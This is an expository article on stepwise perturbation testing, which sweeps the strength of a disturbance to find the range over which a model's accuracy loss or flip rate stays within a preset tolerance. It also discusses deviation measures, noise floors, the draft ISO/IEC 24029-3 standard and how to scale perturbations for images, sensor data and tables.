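# Stepwise perturbation testing: finding the range over which a model stays within tolerance

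## What a stepwise perturbation test measures

A stepwise perturbation test measures how much disturbance a model can take before its behaviour changes by more than a limit the tester sets beforehand. The tester disturbs the model by a small, controlled amount and measures how far its behaviour moves from the undisturbed case, then repeats this with larger disturbances until the change exceeds the limit. The model may be a neural network that labels photographs or a simulation of a river. The disturbance may be noise in the inputs, a change to the internal parameters, or a change in the conditions under which the model runs. The result is the approximate range of that kind of disturbance over which the model stays within the limit.

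### The quantities involved

A *perturbation* is a controlled change to the input, parameters or working conditions of a model f. Its *strength* s is a number for how large the change is, with s = 0 meaning no change. For random noise added to an image, s is usually the standard deviation of the noise, which is roughly the size of the change to a typical pixel. The *baseline* is the behaviour of f at s = 0. The *deviation* D(s) is the measured difference between the behaviour of f at strength s and the baseline, so D(0) = 0. The *tolerance* T is the largest deviation the tester accepts.

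A series of measurements at successive strengths is a *sweep*, and the strength at which the deviation passes the tolerance is a *crossing point*. The *tolerated range* is the largest unbroken interval, starting at 0, on which D(s) is at most T. Its upper end is

s* = the largest s such that D(u) ≤ T for every u between 0 and s.

(If the deviation jumps at the crossing point, s* is the limit of such strengths and may itself lie beyond tolerance. In practice no sweep is fine enough for this to matter.)

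In an invented example, an image classifier labels 920 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, a baseline accuracy of 92%. The tester accepts a drop of up to 5 percentage points, so accuracy has to stay at 87% or above. The tester perturbs each image by adding Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) to every pixel.

| Noise standard deviation (s) | Accuracy (%) | Drop from baseline, D(s) (points) | Within the 5-point tolerance? |
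|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 92.0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.05 | 91.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| 0.10 | 90.9 | 1.1 | yes |
| 0.15 | 89.4 | 2.6 | yes |
| 0.20 | 87.7 | 4.3 | yes |
| 0.25 | 84.1 | 7.9 | no |
| 0.30 | 78.0 | 14 | no |
| 0.40 | 61.0 | 31 | no |
| 0.50 | 40.0 | 52 | no |

The drop is 4.3 points at 0.20 and 7.9 points at 0.25, so the deviation crosses the tolerance between those two strengths. A pair like this, with one strength within tolerance and one beyond it, is called a *bracket*. The tester can report that the classifier stayed within tolerance at every tested strength up to 0.20, but would have to test 0.22 to know whether it stays within tolerance there.

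Real sweeps are similar but use finer steps. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, raised the noise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, scaling it to the natural spread of each input feature. At each step they estimated an error level that the network would stay below with 95% probability. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their fitted curve reached one of the limits they considered, twice the baseline error, at a noise strength of about 0.15 when every pixel received noise, and at about 0.46 when each pixel had a one-in-four chance of receiving it. The tolerated range was about three times as wide in the second case, although the network and the limit were the same, so a tolerated range means little unless the test conditions are reported with it.

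### What a single strength leaves out

Many tests use only one strength, so they give only a pass or a fail. The invented classifier would pass at 0.15 and fail at 0.25, but neither result alone would show how close the limit was. A pass at 0.15 is as compatible with a crossing point of 0.16 as with one of 0.60.

Comparisons between models suffer more. Suppose a second invented classifier, with the same baseline, loses 3.5 points at 0.15 but only 4.5 points at 0.30. The first classifier looks better at 0.15, where it loses only 2.6 points, but at 0.30 it loses 14 while the second is still within tolerance. Such reversals occur in published rankings. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, examined AutoAttack, a fixed set of four algorithms that search for damaging perturbations. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of image classifiers, is based on AutoAttack.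 When they moved the strength away from the benchmark's reference value, nearly every model changed rank. Under one measure of perturbation size, 17 models trained on the CIFAR-10 image set moved by at least five positions, and under another, all ten models on the larger ImageNet set moved by at least two.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer had already proposed plotting the whole curve instead of measuring at one chosen perturbation size in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). Scionis and colleagues point out that guidelines have long recommended this, while benchmarks continued to use a single point.

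A stepwise test still requires a choice that can look arbitrary, but the choice is now the tolerance rather than the perturbation strength. This is usually an improvement, because a tolerance can be justified by what the model is for. Someone who runs a counting system can often say what loss of accuracy would make the counts useless, without knowing anything about noise. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is a software library for disturbing test images in physically realistic ways. Its documentation page *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* recommends that users set acceptable performance from operational consequences before they run anything, and gives an accuracy loss above 5% as an example of a change that matters. Averaging over the entire curve avoids both choices, and Scionis and colleagues do this when they rank models by their total gap to the best curve in the pool. That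 seems right for ranking models, but it is less useful to somebody who has a definite limit and wants to know where the model reaches it.

### When more disturbance does not mean more deviation

A deviation is *monotone* if it never falls as strength rises (D(s₁) ≤ D(s₂) whenever s₁ < s₂). The drops in the invented table are monotone over the strengths tested. If the tester can justify assuming this at all strengths, the 4.3-point drop at 0.20 makes testing the three weaker noise levels unnecessary, and the 7.9-point drop at 0.25 rules out all higher levels. Many shortcuts for finding a crossing point, such as repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, depend on this assumption.

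If the drop at 0.10 in the table were 5.6 points instead of 1.1, the classifier would still be within tolerance at 0.15 and 0.20, but the tolerated range would end somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10. A tester who started at 0.20 and worked upwards would miss this failure and report a range more than twice as long as the true one. This is why the definition includes the words "for every u".

Chance alone can produce such dips. Levene and Harris expect error to generally grow with noise, but warn that at small strengths the measured error may fluctuate around the baseline. Other dips are real, and according to NRTK, a curve on which performance improves and then declines may be a sign that the model is overfitted to particular conditions. The same guide notes that sweeps of a single parameter are often monotone, while sweeps of several parameters together can show complicated interactions.

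Some tests define the deviation so that it is monotone. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2018), a paper on predicting how well network designs generalise, contains one such stepwise test. It starts with a perturbation of scale 10⁻⁹ in a random direction and multiplies the scale by 10^(1/10), about 1.26, at each step. The tolerance is a test error at most 5% higher than on the clean inputs. An input counts as an error if the network misclassifies it anywhere on the straight line between its clean and perturbed versions. Once an input has failed, it therefore stays failed, and the error count cannot go down. This also means that D(s) describes the whole path up to s rather than the behaviour at s itself. The paper reports the median of 100 such runs, over ten batches of 250 inputs and ten random directions.

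The *worst-case deviation* is the largest deviation that any perturbation up to a given strength can cause. It is monotone for a similar reason. Perturbations of size up to 0.2 include all those of size up to 0.1, so raising the limit cannot reduce the worst-case deviation.

### Three questions behind the word "robust"

The word "robust" often leaves unclear whether D(s) is a worst case or something milder. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, tabulate six competing quantities and observe that there has never been agreement on which of them represents robustness. In a stepwise test, each quantity gives a different D(s), and so generally a different crossing point for the same model.

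The invented table records **how much harm a random perturbation does on average**. This is the natural measure for sensor noise, blur or bad weather, where nobody chooses the disturbance to cause trouble. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) expresses it as the probability of a correct label, averaged over a set of corruptions. The paper contrasts this with adversarial robustness, the performance left under the most damaging small change that someone could tailor to the classifier.

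**How much harm can any perturbation up to strength s do?** The answer can be drastically worse, and a calculation by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, shows by how much. Take a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane. If it errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, at noise strength s, then the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

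d = −s Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and d is about 0.23. A noisy copy, however, typically lies at a distance of s√n from the original, where n is the count of numbers that make up the image. For a CIFAR-10 image n is 3,072 and the distance is 5.54. So random changes of length 5.54 fail one time in a hundred, while a well-aimed change less than a twentieth as long fails for certain. Random noise spreads itself over thousands of directions, nearly all of which run alongside the boundary, and the worst perturbation heads straight for it.

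Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks lay close to the linear prediction. (They could not compute the true distance to the nearest error, so they used the nearest error that a search found.) Noise tolerance and distance to the nearest error are therefore related but not interchangeable. Training on noisy images and training on worst-case images each improved both, but noisy images improved noise tolerance more and worst-case images improved the distance more. A range of 0.20 established with random noise does not show that a model is protected against someone who chooses the perturbation deliberately.

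A claim about tolerance can apply to one input or to a whole test set. For a single image and a fixed perturbation, the predicted label either stays the same or changes, so the image's crossing point is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average of this size over all inputs. An average of 0.5 could mean that every image fails near 0.5, or that half fail near 0 and half near 1. Scionis and colleagues distinguish these cases by plotting, for each perturbation strength, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose smallest label-changing perturbation is larger than that strength. Under random noise, a single image can also have an intermediate value, which is the probability that its predicted label stays the same under a random draw of the noise.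 *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) treats this probability as a quantity in its own right.

In the invented example, the drop of 4.3 points at 0.20 means 43 fewer correct images out of 1,000. With the noise, the classifier mislabels at least 43 images that it had labelled correctly, and more than 43 if the noise also corrected some of its errors. The overall drop is within tolerance, but if those images all showed the same rare object, a user might well care more about them than about the total.

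Some definitions set a limit at both levels. They count an input as robust if no more than a small share κ of its perturbed neighbours fail, and then report the share of inputs that qualify. Mu and Lim object that this is hard to interpret and that κ is another parameter to justify. The objection has some force, but in a safety setting the user may need a limit on each input.

### Where the method comes from

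The procedure is much older than neural networks. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, took shape in 1860 with Gustav Fechner's *Elemente der Psychophysik*. In one of its classical techniques, the method of limits, the experimenter starts with a tone too faint to hear and raises it until the listener reports hearing it. Engineers use a similar procedure in step-stress tests, raising the load on a product in stages until it fails. In both cases, earlier steps affect later results, because listeners fall into habits of answering and products accumulate damage. A network with frozen parameters that is restarted for each measurement is unaffected by earlier measurements, so the tester can apply the perturbation strengths in any order.

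In *PsyPhy*, an early application of psychophysical curves to computer vision, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) plotted the accuracy of five well-known image networks against the amount of blur, noise, rotation and other changes. For natural images they used 200 strengths per condition, fixed in advance and spaced more closely near the undisturbed image, so they were using the method of constant stimuli, not the method of limits. They started each class from the image to which the network responded most strongly, so that a perturbation could not strengthen the response. A curve therefore cannot rise above its baseline, but it can still dip and then recover at greater strengths. The curves exposed failures that an overall score would have hidden. When objects were shrunk to 20% of their original size but were still clearly visible, every network's accuracy on a two-way matching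 task fell to about 60% or lower. The researchers compared whole curves and the areas under them without setting a tolerance, and cautioned that for a perturbation with no natural maximum, such as blur, the area depends on the upper bound the experimenter chooses.

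## Choosing the deviation measure and the tolerance

A crossing point depends on how the tester defines the deviation D(s) and where the tester sets the tolerance T. The tester can measure deviation as lost performance, by comparing the model's answers with the true ones, or as changed output, by comparing them with its answers without the perturbation. The two measures can give very different results for the same run.

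### Lost accuracy and changed answers

For M test inputs, let yⱼ be the true label of input j and ŷⱼ(s) the label that the model predicts at strength s. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions,

A(s) = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ŷⱼ(s) = yⱼ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The loss of accuracy is

D_acc(s) = A(0) − A(s).

The *flip rate* is the share of predictions that differ from the model's own baseline predictions,

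D_flip(s) = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ŷⱼ(s) ≠ ŷⱼ(0)].

The second formula does not use the true labels, so a tester can compute a flip rate on unlabelled inputs, such as last week's traffic. But a corrected error raises the flip rate as much as a new one, and a model that repeats the same wrong answers has a flip rate of 0.

Suppose a model sorts 200 customer messages among four departments and gets 160 right. The tester then adds typing errors to the messages.

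| Without typing errors | With typing errors | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 142 |
| right | wrong | 18 |
| wrong | right | 16 |
| wrong | wrong, but a different department | 6 |
| wrong | wrong, same department | 18 |

The model now gets 158 messages right, so accuracy has dropped by 1 percentage point. It has also changed its answer on 40 messages, a flip rate of 20%. With a tolerance of 5%, the model passes on accuracy but fails on flip rate.

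*TIVS* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, sets out the arithmetic behind this. If n_cw answers go from correct to wrong and n_wc from wrong to correct, then

M · D_acc = n_cw − n_wc.

When a question has only two possible answers, M · D_flip = n_cw + n_wc. With more than two, M · D_flip also includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The loss of accuracy therefore can't exceed the flip rate, so a limit on the flip rate also limits the loss of accuracy, but a limit on the loss of accuracy doesn't limit the flip rate.

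This happens with real models too. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that find the right button or field in a screenshot. Each model did 390 tasks with two kinds of instruction, both with and without written reasoning, giving 4,680 comparisons for each change to the page. Shuffling the buttons and restyling the page turned 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits. Zooming the page out to 70% turned 485 hits into misses and 241 misses into hits. Both changes altered about 15% of outcomes, but the restyling lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and the zoom lowered it by 5.2. The change in accuracy was statistically significant in only one of the twelve separate tests of the restyling, but in nine of the twelve tests of the zoom.

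Tran (2026), in *perturber*, reports an even more complete cancellation on school science questions. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but left accuracy almost unchanged. Models with equal flip rates can also lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two language models both flipped about 19.5% of their answers, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other 8.

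Papers define "flip" differently. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts answers that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct, and reports such flips in compressed language models whose accuracy had barely changed. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only changes from correct to incorrect. In the example of the 200 messages, the flip rate is 20% if any changed answer counts, 17% under the 2024 definition, and 9% under the 2026 definition. Only the 2026 definition would meet a tolerance of 10%.

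Accuracy loss suits a user who cares about the total number of errors, while the flip rate suits one who needs consistency, for instance because customers notice when a reworded question gets a different answer. A tester who has labels can record both from the same runs, and should probably do so even if the tolerance applies to only one.

### Numbers, probabilities and text

For a model that outputs a number, the deviation on one input is the absolute error |f_s − f₀| or the relative error |f_s − f₀| / |f₀|, where f₀ is the baseline output and f_s the output at strength s. Suppose a river simulation predicts a dry-season flow of 2 cubic metres per second and a flood peak of 400. A change of 0.3 is a relative error of 15% in the dry season and less than 0.1% at the peak. Relative error exaggerates small changes when the baseline is near zero, and at zero it is undefined. A common remedy is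 to combine the two and accept a change if

|f_s − f₀| ≤ a + r |f₀|.

With a = 0.5 and r = 5%, the simulation may move by 0.6 in the dry season and by 20.5 at the peak.

Many classifiers compute a probability for each label, and these probabilities can shift long before the top label changes. Two common measures of the shift from baseline probabilities p to perturbed probabilities q are

total variation = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| and KL divergence = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

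If the probabilities of two labels move from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.52 and 0.48, the total variation is 0.08 and the KL divergence is about 0.013, although the predicted label stays the same. Such measures detect drift that a flip rate misses, but setting a tolerance on them is hard because few users know how a KL divergence of 0.013 would affect them.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) offers a way to translate. A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a raw score, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let g be the gap between the two highest scores. If independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs every score, the gap moves by a Gaussian amount of standard deviation σ√2, and the top choice flips when that movement outweighs the gap. For small σ this gives

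flip rate ≈ ρ(0) σ / √π,

where ρ(0) is the density of gaps at zero, a measure of how many choices are near ties. With ρ(0) = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, about 1.1% of choices flip. A model with twice as many near ties would flip twice as often under the same noise. KL divergence, by contrast, grows roughly with the square of σ, so halving the noise halves the flips but quarters the divergence. The conversion also varies with the perturbation: at equal KL divergence, the noise produced a median of 14% more flips than the compression methods that the paper measured.

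Generated text is the hardest case because a small perturbation can change an answer's wording without changing its meaning. In *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with a system that translates COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java. They altered the COBOL in ways that do not affect what it does, such as changing the spacing, line breaks, capitals, comments or variable names. They then ran twelve yes/no checks on each translation, because they thought requiring identical Java would be too rigid. The checks included whether the Java could be parsed, whether it compiled, and whether a language model acting as judge scored it at least 5 out of 7.

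The result of a check can change only if the Java changes, but Ackerman and colleagues note that the Java can frequently change while every check gives the same result. On 22 blocks of code with nine altered versions each, an alteration changed the result of at least one check about 29% of the time on average. Renaming variables had the largest effect, especially when the new names were meaningless.

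The 29% figure depends on which checks are on the list. Adding a thirteenth check could raise it but never lower it. Some of the changes were improvements. For example, moving a full stop to a new line often made unparseable Java parseable. The figure also depends on the cut-off for the judge's score, because a fall from 5 to 4 changes the result of the check but a fall from 7 to 5 does not. A tester using such checks has to set the list and the cut-offs along with the tolerance.

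A judge that compares meanings directly makes errors, which become part of the measured deviation. Tran used one to check that altered inputs had kept their meaning, and took two precautions that would also work for outputs. Tran recorded how much the text had changed, so that a verdict of "same meaning" could not simply reflect near-identical wording, and included a control group of alterations that did change the content. The judge accepted 15% of the control group as having the same meaning, against 67% of the alterations under study. This gap shows that the judge could detect changes in meaning, but one that misses 15% of them is too inaccurate for a tolerance of a few per cent.

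### Where the tolerance comes from

The tolerance often comes from an error budget. If a service needs 87% accuracy and the model starts at 92%, it can lose 5 points. If the operator expects to lose 1 point by compressing the model and 1.5 points as the cameras age, 2.5 points remain for the perturbation under test. This assumes that the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses. It may not, and the tester can only find out by applying all the changes together.

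Other tolerances depend on how the output is used. If a flood barrier has 10 cm to spare, the model can underpredict the water level by at most 10 cm. A build system cannot use Java that does not parse, so the tolerance for parsing failures may be close to zero, while the same project could tolerate considerable variation in style.

However the tolerance is chosen, it has to exceed the variation that the model shows without any perturbation. Many language models choose their words partly at random, and even when they don't, small differences in how a computer groups its calculations can change the output when two options score almost equally. The tester measures this variation by running the baseline twice and applying the deviation formula to the two runs.

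The floor can account for the whole effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines how often language models change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. For all but one of the closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, reordering changed the answer about as often as asking the identical question again. The exception was gpt-6-luna, for which reordering clearly changed more answers than repetition did. Without the repeat runs, a tester would have attributed the changes to option order for every model.

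One remedy is to count only the excess over the floor. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on shrinking a decision model, describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland do this for quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits. They subtract the flips that occur when they merely restart the model, change the software that runs it or process the inputs in different batches. Suppose the floor is 6% and the flip rate under perturbation is 8%. A tolerance of 5% on the raw flip rate is useless because the model exceeds it at s = 0. The excess is 2 percentage points, and a tolerance of 3 points on the excess is testable if there are enough inputs to keep sampling error small.

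Accuracy usually has a lower noise floor than the flip rate, because random changes in opposite directions cancel. If 3% of answers go from right to wrong between two baseline runs and another 3% go from wrong to right, the flip rate is 6% but accuracy is unchanged. A small tolerance may therefore be testable with accuracy but not with the flip rate.

A model may deviate even at a perturbation strength labelled zero. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) reports flip rates that frequently exceed 20% at zero on its strength scale when the perturbation alters the question. A tolerance below the flip rate at zero would leave no tolerated range on such a scale, whatever causes the flips.

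### Absolute or relative, average or per input

A limit of "5%" on accuracy can mean several things, and the differences grow as the model improves.

| Tolerance | Lowest accepted accuracy, baseline 92% | Lowest accepted accuracy, baseline 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by at most 5 points | 87% | 94% |
| Accuracy falls by at most 5% of its baseline value | 87.4% | 94.05% |
| Errors at most double | 84% | 98% |

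For the 99% model, a drop of 5 points means six times as many errors. If people have to clean up after each error, and the operator has hired enough of them for the baseline, it makes sense to limit the error rate to a multiple of the baseline. Levene and Harris considered a limit of this kind, a doubling of the baseline error. It is a poor basis for comparing models, because the 99% model would fail at 97.9% accuracy while the 92% model would pass at 84%. An absolute limit allows the same drop for both models, but it can be too loose for a weak model. A yes/no classifier with 60% accuracy is only 10 points better than guessing, and a 5-point drop would remove half of that advantage.

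A limit on the average can also allow large deviations on individual inputs. If the river simulation has 20 measuring stations and the predicted water level moves by 1 cm at 19 of them and by 30 cm at the last, the average change is about 2.5 cm. That is well within a 10 cm tolerance, even though the change at the last station is three times the tolerance.

Alternatively, the tester can set a limit for each input and choose what share of inputs may exceed it. Setting the share at zero makes the result depend on how many inputs the tester tries. If one input in a thousand fails, a test with 100 inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no failure, while a test with 5,000 inputs has less than a 1% chance. A small permitted share, such as 0.5%, gives a more stable criterion, and the tester can add a separate limit for inputs on which failure would be dangerous.

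Limits for groups of inputs lie between the two. In the public health study, Mistral-7B's flip rate ranged from 15% to 38% across tasks, while Llama 3.1-8B's stayed between 5% and 11%. An overall average would describe Llama 3.1-8B fairly but would be misleading for Mistral-7B.

### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a standard that covers many of these choices. The draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is dated December 2025 and describes statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO, 2025). Two earlier parts of the series have been published, an overview (ISO, 2021) and a part on formal methods, which prove properties mathematically (ISO, 2023). Voting on the third part closed in April 2026, and ISO still listed it as under development after the vote.

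The draft defines *stability* as a system's ability to keep its output unchanged under specified perturbations of the input. It defines *sensitivity* as the system's ability to keep the output within a certain neighbourhood, or the variation in its confidence, when the input varies. This differs from everyday use, in which a sensitive system is one that reacts strongly. A flip rate measures departures from stability, and a limit on numerical error is a requirement on sensitivity. The draft suggests injecting random noise of increasing magnitude as one way to evaluate stability, which amounts to a sweep.

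Its clauses on thresholds distinguish the same cases as its deviation measures. If the tester measures lost performance, the system counts as robust when the drop is below a threshold. If the tester checks the response to a perturbation directly, the threshold applies to the percentage of test cases that fail. For methods that estimate the probability of a violation, another clause similarly sets a critical probability. These rules give a pass or a fail for a stated perturbation, so the tester would have to apply them at every step of the sweep to obtain a tolerated range.

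Under each of these clauses, developers must fix the threshold "ahead of the assessment", based on the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice. They must also document why they chose it. They should normally set it when they first specify the system, but if they have not, they may set it during development in light of baseline performance. They can therefore measure the floor first, but they cannot choose the threshold after seeing the perturbed results. Otherwise, a tester who measured a drop of 7.9 points could set the tolerance at 8 and gain another step of range.

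The draft reasonably sets no numerical thresholds, since it covers neural networks of every kind, and a loss of 5 points that nobody would notice in a photo album could be unacceptable in a medical device. A single number would also mean different things for different measures, as the COBOL checks and the competing definitions of a flip show. The drawback is that a developer can pass by choosing a lenient threshold and writing a plausible justification, and two systems that pass may differ greatly in what they tolerate.

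Leaving the numbers out of a general standard seems right, because standards for particular uses can set them with far better knowledge of the consequences. Until they do, a statement that a system met its threshold is of little use on its own. If developers also publish the threshold, its justification and the deviation at each perturbation strength, readers with a stricter limit can find the range that applies to them.

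## Choosing the perturbation and its strength scale

A tolerated range is meaningful only if its scale is stated. Noise of strength 0.2 covers a photograph in heavy grain if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but is invisible if they run from 0 to 255. The tester therefore has to publish the formula for the perturbation and the units of its strength s along with the tolerance.

### Noise, brightness and contrast

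Let x be the value of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let m be the image's mean pixel value. The table gives the formulas for three simple perturbations.

| Perturbation | Formula | What s is | Result for x = 0.7, m = 0.5, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | x′ = x + s z, with a new z for each pixel from a standard normal distribution | standard deviation of the noise | between 0.5 and 0.9 about two times in three |
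| Brightness shift | x′ = x + s | amount added to every pixel | 0.9 |
| Contrast scaling | x′ = m + (1 − s)(x − m) | share of the contrast removed | 0.66 |

The same strength, s = 0.2, changes an image by different amounts depending on the perturbation. The root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change to a pixel) is 0.2 for the brightness shift and about 0.2 for the noise. Contrast scaling changes each pixel value in proportion to its distance from the mean, so its root-mean-square change is only 0.05 if the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25.

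Many image libraries set contrast with a factor c, which is 1 for an untouched image and falls as the perturbation grows. Converting it to a strength s = 1 − c keeps the baseline at zero. Brightness can go up or down, and a model may tolerate a shift of +0.3 but only −0.1, so brightening and darkening need separate sweeps.

The maximum pixel value is 1, which is white, so software normally reduces any higher value to 1. A brightness shift of 0.2 therefore raises a pixel at 0.95 by only 0.05 and leaves a white background unchanged. The applied strength is then less than the requested strength, and the gap widens as s rises.

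### Four kinds of scale

The simplest scale is the raw parameter in the code, such as the standard deviation of the noise or the width of a blur in pixels. Anyone with the same code and data can repeat the test, but the values rarely apply to other data. A 3-pixel blur spans about a tenth of the width of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image but is hardly noticeable in a photograph 3,000 pixels wide.

Raw values are also awkward when a model has several inputs in different units. Noise of 5 is large for a temperature in degrees and negligible for an air pressure in pascals. A normalised scale solves this by giving input j noise of standard deviation s σⱼ, where σⱼ is the input's standard deviation in the data. Levene and Harris scaled their noise this way. If temperature has a standard deviation of 8 degrees and pressure one of 900 pascals, s = 0.1 means 0.8 degrees and 90 pascals. At a tropical site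 where temperature has a standard deviation of only 3 degrees, however, it means 0.3 degrees. Two sites can therefore report the same tolerated range for sensors of very different quality, and readers can't see the difference unless the sites also publish σⱼ.

Physical units, such as distance in metres, are the easiest for a user to apply. Someone who knows that a detector stays within tolerance up to 800 metres can compare that range with the distances at the camera's planned site. NRTK uses ground range as one of its strength parameters, and its guidance is to sweep over distances that occur in deployment. However, the tester needs a model of the camera to convert metres into pixels, and any error in that model affects the result. Equal steps in metres also change the network's input by unequal amounts. An object 40 pixels wide at 200 metres is 20 pixels wide at 400 metres and 10 at 800,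 so it loses 20 pixels over the first 200 metres of extra distance and only 10 over the next 400.

An ordinal scale consists of numbered severity levels. ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, has five levels for each type of corruption. Fixed levels suit a public benchmark because everyone tests on the same images, but they suit a stepwise test less well because the numbers give only an order. The step from level 3 to level 4 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2. If a model passes at level 3 and fails at level 4, a tester cannot locate the point where the model leaves tolerance more exactly without knowing the parameters behind the levels.

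Level 3 of blur and level 3 of noise have even less in common. Each is the third entry in its own list, and the values in the two lists were chosen separately. If a model stays within tolerance up to level 4 on noise but only level 2 on blur, it may be weak against blur, or the blur list may be harsher.

### A severity scale from 0 to 1

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, replaced levels with a continuous scale and published the parameters behind it. Their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, covers models that forecast air pollution, wind-turbine output, the state of an electricity transformer and road traffic from the last 96 hours of sensor readings. It has eight kinds of fault, all with a severity s between 0 and 1. The severity map is

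θ(s) = θ_min + s (θ_max − θ_min),

where θ is the fault's own parameter, θ_min is its harmless value and θ_max is the strongest value tested. Attenuation, which shrinks a signal, runs from a factor of 1 to a factor of 0.25, so at s = 0.6 the factor is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55. If the scale had five equal levels, s = 0.6 would be level 3.

| Fault | Parameter θ | s = 0 | s = 0.6 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
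| Drift | constant offset, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Attenuation | factor applied to the signal | 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Noise | noise level, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Spike | height of one outlier, in standard deviations | 0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Time stretch | resampling factor | 1 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Time compression | resampling factor | 1 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Stuck sensor | share of the readings frozen | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
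| Missing data | share of the readings missing | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

There is no obvious way to tell whether a sensor stuck for 60% of the time is a bigger disturbance than an offset of 0.45. Even faults measured in the same unit are hard to compare. At s = 0.6, drift moves all 96 readings of an affected sensor by 0.45, while a spike moves one reading by 4.5. The drift is almost ten times as large by the sum of the changes, but only a tenth as large by the biggest single change. Their Euclidean lengths (the square root of the sum of squared changes) are nearly equal, at 4.4 for the drift and 4.5 for the spike.

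The choice of θ_max matters just as much. Suppose a forecasting model leaves tolerance at an offset of 0.45. Its crossing point for drift is s = 0.6, but it would have been 0.3 if the scale had ended at 1.5 instead of 0.75. Windmann and colleagues were guided partly by reported faults, such as aerospace studies of sensors that scale a signal by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7. But they describe the endpoints as standard stress settings, not estimates of what happens in the field, and say that equal severity need not mean equal physical magnitude. A tester who borrows the scale should therefore report the offset of 0.45 along with the severity of 0.6.

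Severity also controls how many sensors fail. For six of the eight faults plus stuck sensors, that is, for everything except missing data, the number affected at any s above 0 is

k(s) = 1 + ⌊s (⌈m/2⌉ − 1)⌋,

where m is the number of eligible sensors, ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With the transformer's seven sensors, one fails at low severity, a second joins at s = 1/3, a third at 2/3 and a fourth at 1. A jump in the deviation at 1/3 could therefore come from the extra sensor and have little to do with stronger noise. This matters less in the benchmark itself, which draws severities at random and averages the errors, than it would in a search for a crossing point. For that purpose it seems better to hold the number of sensors fixed, as Windmann and colleagues do in one of their supplementary tests.

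### Tabular data

Many models work on tables, with a row for each customer or house and a column for each feature, such as income or floor area. *Robustness*, a documentation page for PiML, a Python toolbox for interpretable models, describes two ways to perturb numerical columns. One of them, *raw perturbation*, adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is λ times the column's, so λ sets the strength of the noise relative to the column's spread.

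This works badly for skewed columns. The page's example column contains 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. Its standard deviation is about 19, so λ = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.9. That scrambles the seven small values, which differ by at most 2, but hardly affects the 40s and the 50. It can also produce a value such as 2.7 or −1 in a column of counts.

*Quantile perturbation* replaces each value with its position in the sorted column (0.1 to 1.0 in PiML's example), adds uniform noise between −λ/2 and λ/2, and converts the new position back into a value. In the example, noise of 0.12 moves a 3 at position 0.7 to 0.82, which rounds to 0.8, where the value is 40. The same noise would move the 3 at position 0.5 to 0.62, which rounds to 0.6, where the value is still 3. Every perturbed value is one that occurs in the column, but the strength is uniform in ranks and very uneven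 in the original units. The method therefore fits best where rank matters more than distance in those units.

*Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes an adaptive method that adds less Gaussian noise where the data are crowded and more where they are sparse. The method also correlates the noise across related columns. If unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises, the perturbed rows show the same pattern.

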